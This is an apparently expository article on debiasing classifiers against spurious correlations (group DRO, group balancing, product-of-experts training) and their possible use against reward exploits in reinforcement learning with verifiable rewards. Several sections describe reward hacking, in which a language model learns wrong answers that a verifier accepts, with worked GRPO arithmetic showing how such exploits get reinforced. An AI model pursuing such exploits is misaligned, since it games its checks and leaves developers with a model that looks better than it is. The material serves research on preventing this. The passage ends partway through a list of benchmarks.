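# Debiasing methods for spurious correlations and their use against reward exploits in reinforcement learning

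## Shortcuts in training data and wrong answers that earn reward

Supervised learning trains a model on examples labeled with the right answer. Training data often contain a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the task is about, such as the scenery behind an animal in a photograph. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. A model that relies on it does well on data that resemble its training data, but fails when the feature no longer predicts the label. Debiasing methods change training to stop a model from relying on a shortcut that its developers know of or suspect.

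A problem that looks similar arises in a newer kind of training, in which developers improve language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, an automatic check passes or fails each one, and training makes the passing answers more likely. Some wrong answers pass the check, and a model that finds them can earn full reward while getting worse at the task. This resemblance raises the question of whether debiasing methods would help there too.

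### Birds and their backgrounds

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes two well-known cases. An image classifier recognized cows on grassland but missed them in unusual places such as beaches, because it had learned to use grass to predict "cow". A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and could then make a decent guess about the patient from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

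An ordinary test set does not reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. Developers usually make one by splitting their data at random, so if cows appear on grass in the training data, they also do in the test data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always in two corners and the moons in the other two. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each be enough to separate the two classes in such data. The network had learned position, but the researchers could tell only after they moved the objects.

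In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem with a shortcut they could control. They cut birds out of photographs, labeled each one a waterbird or a landbird, and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Classifying by background alone therefore gets 95% of the training images right. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

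A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and shortcut feature. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does not use the groups. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total. If the background is also easier to learn than the bird, ERM will favor the background, according to the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

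Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where it does worst) was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points.

A later run shows where the errors fall. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, repeated ERM on Waterbirds, chose its settings to favor the worst group, and got these test accuracies:

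| Group | Accuracy under ERM |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.6% |

The average, weighted as before, is again 97.3%, while the unweighted mean of the four rows is 85.4%. Landbirds on water are roughly three times as common in training as waterbirds on land, but the model did hardly better on them, so rarity alone does not explain the errors. No one would have noticed the problem during training, because the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It learned nothing from those exceptions that carried over to new birds.

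Three other benchmarks are common in this research. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words such as "never", which often appear in the contradictions. In CivilComments, which *WILDS* (2020) includes in its collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the label correlates with mentions of certain demographic identities. Models trained with ERM have a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy on all three.

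| Benchmark | Groups | ERM average | ERM worst group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | 4 | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 82.5% | 65.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CivilComments | 16, overlapping | 92.2% | 56.0% | *WILDS* |

The worst group may not be the smallest, or the one a practitioner would guess. The smallest group in MultiNLI holds sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation. Liu and colleagues measured 80.4% accuracy on that group, against 67.9% on neutral pairs with a negation. On CivilComments, the model in their run correctly classified 96.3% of the non-toxic comments mentioning Christians but only 57.4% of the toxic ones, although one would expect it to call harmless comments toxic because they mention a religion.

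### Rewards from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning needs no label for each example. The model, here called the policy, produces a response, called a rollout, and a reward determines whether training makes similar responses more or less common. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check replaces the learned model of human preferences that usually sets the reward. For school mathematics, the check compared the last number in the response with the known answer. For instruction following, it tested whether the response met a stated constraint. Responses that passed earned a fixed reward, and all others earned zero. The objective also subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted from its starting point.

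The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects a response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by how they work. Some compare a final answer with a key, some run code against tests or pass a proof to a proof checker, and some are language models that act as judges. Accepting a correct response is a true positive, accepting an incorrect one is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative.

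The mix of false negatives and false positives varies widely between checkers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in the survey produced 10.4% false negatives, mostly of the kind expected from a program that compares strings, and no false positives. A language model judging answers on the same set produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Even a formal proof checker can certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

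An exploit (also called an "accepted error" or "hack") is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. The term does not imply that the policy intends anything. The effect on training depends on whether the verifier's errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which do not depend on the particular response once its correctness is fixed, from systematic errors, which occur when the response has a recognizable trait, such as a certain word or layout. Training can teach a policy to produce that trait, but it cannot teach a policy to trigger random errors.

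The difference in outcome is large. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model's score on the mathematics set still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean training. The researchers planted these errors, and an exploit in an ordinary verifier may be much harder to reach, since in the same study the model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

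Exploits also differ in how many prompts they work on. A judge model with a general weakness may accept the same empty response on every prompt, while a mistake in an answer key rewards a specific wrong number on a single question. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measures this by universality, the share of training prompts on which the verifier accepts the same wrong response.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's reward rises while its performance on the real task falls. This is hard to observe as it happens. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that earlier researchers inferred it from later evaluations, held-out tests, probes or anecdote because they lacked the true reward for individual rollouts.

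### One update, sixteen rollouts

To see what an exploit does to training, it helps to follow the arithmetic of one update. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The "group" in its name is this set of rollouts, and has no connection with the groups of Waterbirds. Each rollout receives an advantage:

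advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A rollout gets a positive advantage if it scores above the mean and a negative one if it scores below, and the update raises or lowers its probability accordingly.

Suppose a prompt has 16 rollouts, of which 4 are correct answers, 4 are exploits and 8 are failures. The verifier gives reward 1 to the correct answers and exploits, and 0 to the failures. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. The table also shows what the same rollouts would get from a verifier that made no errors, where the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

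| Rollouts | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with an error-free verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4 | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Exploits | 4 | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Failures | 8 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

(The exact values depend on which convention for the standard deviation an implementation uses, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises about GRPO in general. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 inside the standard deviation turns the 1 into 0.97. Correct answers and exploits stay equal either way.)

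With the false positives, training pushes the model toward the exploits instead of away from them, and the push toward the correct answers falls from 1.73 to 1. Half of the total upward push on this prompt goes to wrong responses.

The problem is worse on harder prompts. If the policy finds no correct answer and its 16 rollouts are 4 exploits and 12 failures, each exploit gets an advantage of +1.73, and the update reinforces only the exploits. If the verifier accepts all 16, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, whether the answers are right or wrong. A policy that has settled on an exploit for some prompt therefore gets no correction from that prompt.

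Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct. The setup encouraged exploits, since each prompt contained a hint that produced one if copied, and exploits made up 30% of the demonstrations in the model's earlier training. The experiment therefore illustrates how wide the gap between reward and correctness can become, but does not estimate how often such a gap occurs.

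### The analogy and its question

On most Waterbirds images, a model can lower its loss either by using the background or by recognizing the bird. In RLVR, an exploit raises the reward as much as a correct answer does. In both cases, training can reinforce either behavior, though the developers wanted only one. Li and colleagues use the older vocabulary of spurious correlations for reward exploits when they describe every false positive as "an exploitable shortcut".

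For classifiers, the choice of debiasing method depends on what the practitioner knows about the shortcut. If they know the group of every training example, they can use group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst group's loss. If they can only describe the shortcut, they can build a bias-only model, which is limited to predicting from the shortcut, and train the main model alongside it. If they can't describe it, they can train a model once, collect the examples it gets wrong, and train again with more weight on those.

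Someone running RLVR can be in any of these positions. They may have a trusted check of which accepted rollouts are correct, a detector for one familiar exploit, or only a suspicion that the reward has been rising too easily. Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's own record is not, in general, enough to confirm or rule out that suspicion. The question is whether the classifier debiasing method suited to each position can still favor correct answers when exploits earn the same reward.

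## When the group of every example is known: worst-group training and balancing

A practitioner who knows the group of every training example can use group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on large neural networks. New examples don't need group labels, so the trained model can classify a photograph without a label for its background.

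### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO is a special case of an older idea, distributionally robust optimization (DRO). A developer first chooses an uncertainty set, which is the collection of data distributions the model might be used on. Training then looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in the set. A common uncertainty set is every distribution within some distance of the training data, but this can include implausible distributions, and guarding against those can make a model overly pessimistic.

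Sagawa and colleagues used what they knew about the shortcut to choose a narrower set, which contains every mixture of the groups. For Waterbirds, this means the same four kinds of picture in any proportions. A mixture gives each group g a share q_g, where the shares are at least zero and add up to 1. If L_g is the model's average loss on group g, its loss on the mixture is

q_1 L_1 + q_2 L_2 + … + q_m L_m

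This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when that group has the whole share. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, and the objective becomes

minimize over models: max(L_1, L_2, …, L_m)

The same holds for error rates. In Liu and colleagues' ERM run, for example, the error rate on waterbirds on land was 27.4%, and no mixture of the four Waterbirds groups could give a higher one.

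### Updating the group weights

The most direct algorithm would measure every group's loss, train on the worst group for a step, and repeat. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, describe group DRO this way as a first approximation. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this type was unstable in some settings, so theirs shifts attention between groups gradually. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

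1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one of its examples.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on the example and η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, scaling the update by the group's weight.

A simplified version is easier to follow by hand. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the rule with each group's average loss over all its training examples, so that every group's weight changes at once. Suppose there are two groups with equal weights and the step size is 0.5:

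| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average loss | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.105 | 2.226 |
| Weight × factor | 0.553 | 1.113 |
| New weight | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The new weights are the fourth row divided by its sum, 1.665. Group B counts twice as much as group A in the next model update. If the losses didn't change, another round would give weights of 0.20 and 0.80, and after five rounds group B would have 97% of the weight. Normally the model updates lower group B's loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

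The losses affect the new weights only through their difference. Losses of 1.2 and 2.6 would give the same new weights, because the extra factor is the same for both groups and cancels when the weights are rescaled. If both losses are close to zero, both factors are close to 1 and the weights barely change.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant factor, where T is the number of steps. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover the cases they cared about, but the algorithm worked well in their experiments and added less than 5% to the running time.

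Mucsányi and colleagues point out that if one group has many more wrong labels than the others, its loss will stay high unless the model memorizes the errors. Group DRO will then keep putting weight on examples from which the model can learn nothing useful.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. With the usual settings, networks trained with either ERM or group DRO correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group.

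Group DRO has a problem when a network fits every training example. The loss is then near zero in every group, so the average and the maximum are both near zero, and a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The errors on rare groups appear only on new examples, which neither objective measures.

The researchers therefore used two methods to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The first was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty (also called weight decay), which adds the sum of the squared parameters, times a coefficient, to the loss. They raised the coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping, which meant training the image networks for one epoch (a single pass through the data) instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. All figures below are test accuracies.

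| Dataset and setting | ERM worst group | Group DRO worst group | ERM average | Group DRO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
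| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but it was ahead by 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as no improvement on any of the three datasets, which doesn't fit their own Waterbirds figure.

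Regularization helped group DRO and hurt ERM on both image datasets. A regularized network that can't fit every training example will get some wrong, and the objective determines which ones. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage in training carried over to new images.

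The early-stopping rows exaggerate the difference between ERM and group DRO. ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% with early stopping but 60.0% without it. With each method at its best setting in the table, group DRO outperforms ERM by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

Some forms of regularization work only on some networks. For BERT on MultiNLI, stronger ℓ2 penalties gave similar or worse worst-group accuracy, and only early stopping helped.

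### Small groups and imperfect groups

Even with a strong penalty, a model generalizes worse on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds run, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A model with equal training losses in all groups would therefore do worst on new examples from the small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

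minimize over models: the maximum over groups of (L_g + C/√n_g)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best on validation data. This adds 2/√56 = 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 2/√3498 = 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group's loss therefore has to be about 0.23 lower than the large group's for the two adjusted losses to be equal. The same additions would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to an average loss doesn't change which model minimizes it.

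With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high favored the small groups so much that performance on landbirds on land began to drop.

Group DRO can help a lot even when the group labels contain only a rough proxy for the shortcut, at least when the dataset is as large as CelebA. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers withheld the gender label and supplied five other attributes. One, wearing lipstick, is related to gender, and the other four, such as smiling and wearing eyeglasses, were distractors. Combined with hair color, these made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for ERM.

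The method is more fragile when the contents of a group change, because its uncertainty set covers changes in the groups' proportions but relies on each group's training examples being typical of that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this by rearranging CelebA so that blond men never wore glasses in the training set and always did in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original split. They then trained a version that also guards against small changes in the network's internal representation of each example, with a larger allowance for smaller groups. It reached 72.1%, recovering less than half of the loss.

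### Balancing the groups instead

Two simpler methods use the same group labels. Reweighting scales each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that every group contributes equally to the total. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Developers often get the same effect by sampling equally from each group. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds (56 from each of the four groups) and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

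Reweighting sets each group's weight by its size alone, while group DRO sets the weights according to the groups' losses. This difference matters when a large group is hard or a small one is easy. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample with two data points and one adjustable parameter. The model with the lowest worst-case loss has a loss of 0.6 on both points, but minimizing any weighted average of the two losses gives a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

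In their experiments, with penalties and stopping times tuned for each method, reweighting came close to group DRO on the image datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA, against 88.9%. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, ran a broader comparison. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each of four datasets, ran every combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tested versions that balance only the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, which doesn't require knowing the shortcut. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

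| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

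Among the three methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was on MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than 8 points ahead. Group subsampling did about as well on the other datasets while training on a small fraction of the data. Its median time per epoch was 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying group subsampling first.

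They suggest that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is weak. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features. Balancing the groups raises that share to half, either by discarding over 95% of the data or by repeating a few rare examples many times. Group DRO can limit its reweighting to what the losses require. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier failure of reweighting on the same dataset.

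The ERM scores in this table are also much higher than those of Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 85.5% here and 63.7% in their tuned comparison. Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including the number of examples per update. Their best ERM run used 4 examples per update, while Sagawa and colleagues used 128. With ERM tuned this well, group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds was only 1.6 points, less than the variation between group DRO runs.

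That tuning also relied on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for group subsampling. A practitioner who can get only a few group labels may do best to use them for validation.

### Why weights lose their effect

Reweighting has the same weakness as group DRO when a network fits all its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images on average, slightly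 more than the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

The usual classification loss explains much of this. Let the margin m be how far the network's score for an example lies on the correct side. Once the example is well classified, its loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as making the margin smaller by ln w. For a weight of 62 this is about 4.1, which is a big difference when margins are around 5. But a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, which increases all the margins. Once they are in the hundreds, a shift of 4.1 hardly matters.

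Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. Training approaches the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples whatever the weights are, and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there. The error shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, so weights can still matter in a training run of ordinary length. Byrd and Lipton had to train BERT for over 100 epochs before the effect of extreme weights settled, while developers typically fine-tune it for 3 or 4.

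Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each update adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but the parameters can only move in directions that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits all the examples, so every weighting that brings the training error to zero ends there. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks.

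Their theory also explains why Sagawa and colleagues needed such strong penalties. For wide networks with squared error, if the penalized model's training loss falls below a small ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A penalty therefore makes a difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. These results assume linear models or extremely wide networks, trained without early stopping, so they don't rule out the gains in the tables above.

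Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest why the solution that all weightings share is bad for rare groups. They argue that large models tend toward solutions that require memorizing few examples. A model that uses the background gets most of Waterbirds right and has to memorize only the 240 exceptions. If recognizing the bird predicts the training labels less reliably, a model that relies on it could have to memorize more.

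Their experiments with reweighting fit this account. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while wider networks, which fit the training data perfectly, had errors above 60%. In a simulation, making the groups equal in size reversed the pattern, and the large models did best on the worst group.

Subsampling avoids the problem because it removes examples instead of weighting them. With most of the majority examples gone, using the background no longer greatly reduces how much the network must memorize, and different examples lie nearest the boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling a class did change a network's predictions after long training. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

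Someone who wants to keep all the data can change the loss instead. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers? (2021)* studies losses that fall as a power of the margin, such as 1/m. With this loss, a weight of 62 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 62, since 62/m = 1/(m/62). Scaling up the parameters doesn't cancel this factor, so the weights keep their effect even in a model that fits every training example.

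## When the shortcut can be modelled: training beside a bias-only model

Group methods need to know the shortcut feature of every training example. Often a practitioner can describe a shortcut but can't label it this way, because it takes too many forms. In MultiNLI, for instance, the second sentence alone gives away a good deal about the answer, through negation words and many other details of wording. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, ask only for a bias-only model. Their procedure has four steps:

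1. Build the bias-only model and train it on the ordinary training data.
2. Freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. Train the main model on the same data, but compute the loss from the combined prediction of the two models.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

During the third step, the bias-only model already supplies whatever the shortcut can predict, so the main model has less to gain from learning the shortcut too. (Inoculation prompting, in which developers request an unwanted behavior in the training prompt so that a language model has less reason to adopt it in general, follows similar reasoning.)

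Any predictor that gives a probability for each class can serve as the bias-only model. For questions about images, Clark and colleagues used a model that was given only the type of question, such as "how many". For sentence pairs, they used a linear classifier with five measures of how closely the words of the two sentences match. For reading comprehension, they used a model that picked the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question.

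### Multiplying two predictions

The simplest way to combine the models is a product of experts, which researchers have since also applied to reward models (learned scorers of a language model's answers). Let p be the main model's probabilities for the classes and b the bias-only model's. The combined prediction is

softmax(log p + log b)

This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each class and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

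Suppose there are three classes and the main model hasn't learned anything yet, so it gives each class a probability of 1/3. The combined prediction is then b, because multiplying every class's probability in b by 1/3 and rescaling leaves b unchanged. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's raw score (logit) for the true class is the combined probability of that class minus 1. The gradient's size measures how strongly the example pushes that score up.

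| Bias-only probability of the true class | Combined probability | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No bias-only model | 0.33 | 0.67 |

An example the shortcut gets right has less than a third of its usual influence, and one it gets wrong has about a third more than usual.

The difference grows as the main model learns. Suppose it now gives the true class 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. Without a bias-only model, the gradient would be 0.4. If the bias-only model gives the true class 0.1 and puts 0.8 on one of the wrong classes, the three products are 0.06, 0.16 and 0.02. The true class gets 0.06/0.24 = 0.25 of the total, and the gradient is 0.75. If the bias-only model gives the true class 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the gradient is only 0.08. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern for two classes.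 When the bias-only model is confidently wrong, the main model keeps receiving gradients even from examples it already classifies correctly.

The product also has a justification in probability theory. Split an example into the shortcut feature s and everything else, r. The aim is a main model that computes p(c | r), the probability of class c without the shortcut. Assume that s and r are independent once the class is fixed. Then Bayes' rule gives

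p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) × p(s | c, r)

= p(c | r) × p(s | c)

∝ p(c | r) × p(c | s) / p(c)

The second line uses the independence assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule again. The bias-only model estimates p(c | s). If that estimate is correct and the product fits the data, the main model learns p(c | r). Clark and colleagues leave out p(c), which makes no difference when all classes are equally common, as in MultiNLI.

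In a two-class task, adding log b shifts the main model's margin on each example by a fixed amount. If the bias-only model gives the true class a probability of 0.1, the shift is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. On a well-classified example, this has the same effect as multiplying the loss by a weight of 9. So a product of experts should lose its influence in very long training, as weights do, though ordinary fine-tuning is too short for that.

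### Trusting the shortcut only where it works

Often the main model can tell from the rest of an example whether the shortcut is reliable there, which breaks the independence assumption. Clark and colleagues propose learned-mixin for such cases:

softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The factor g(x) is never negative, and a small extra layer computes it from the main model's internal representation of the example. At g = 1 the formula is a product of experts, and at g = 0 the bias-only model has no effect.

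This flexibility means training can set g to zero everywhere and let the main model learn the shortcut after all. A variant called learned-mixin +H discourages this by adding a penalty proportional to the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b). Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. It is highest at g = 0, so the penalty pushes g up.

They compare these methods with a simpler one, reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the bias-only probability of the true label. In the three-class example, the weights are 0.2 and 0.9. The gradients on the true class then have the same ratio as under a product of experts, but those on the wrong classes differ. Where the bias-only model puts 0.8 on one wrong class and 0.1 on the other, a product of experts pushes the first down by 0.8 and the second by 0.1. Reweighting pushes both down by 0.3, because the weight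 doesn't depend on which wrong class has the higher bias-only probability.

### Three planted shortcuts

To find out when each method fails, Clark and colleagues planted shortcuts in MultiNLI. They added a token to the start of the second sentence and gave the bias-only model nothing but that token. In the test set the token was random, so a model that relied on it would lose accuracy. They built three versions:

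- **Indicator:** the token names the correct class 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** the token names the correct class only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules one class out.
- **Dependent:** a second token, at the end of the sentence, shows whether the first can be trusted. In 80% of examples the second token is "0" and the first is right 90% of the time. In the rest it is "1" and the first is random.

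| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Training with random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The last row shows the model's performance when there is no shortcut to learn. All the methods come fairly close to that performance on Indicator, but reweighting recovers little of the lost performance on Excluder.

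The weights explain why. On Indicator, a bias-only model that has learned the frequencies gives weights of 0.2 to examples that follow the shortcut and 0.9 to the exceptions. The exceptions are 20% of the data but get 53% of the total weight. On Excluder, the bias-only model splits its probability between the two classes that the token hasn't ruled out, so 97% of the examples get a weight of about 0.5. The exceptions get 0.97, which raises their share of the total weight only from 3% to about 5.5%. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a small number of examples free of the bias. A product of experts does well on Excluder because its combined prediction already gives the excluded class a probability of only about 3%, so the training loss would fall little if the main model also learned to exclude that class.

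On the Dependent data, the product of experts overcorrects. When the second token is "1", the first token names a random class, but the bias-only model receives only the first token and still favors that class. The main model receives both tokens and learns to lower its own probability for that class to cancel the error. This improves the combined prediction during training, but the main model keeps the correction when it is used alone. On these examples, it gave the named class an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%.

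Learned-mixin gave that class 34.5%. It had learned a g close to 0 where the first token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere, so the main model had nothing to cancel.

### Tests built to break the shortcut

The planted shortcuts are unusually clean, since the bias-only model receives exactly the feature that the researchers added. Clark and colleagues also used existing datasets whose test sets break a known shortcut:

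- **VQA-CP** asks questions about images. The most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test, so that "What sport…" questions mostly have the answer "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.
- **HANS** consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. In MultiNLI such overlap usually means that the second sentence follows from the first, but in HANS it does so only half the time.
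- **Adversarial SQuAD** adds a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading comprehension test. It resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

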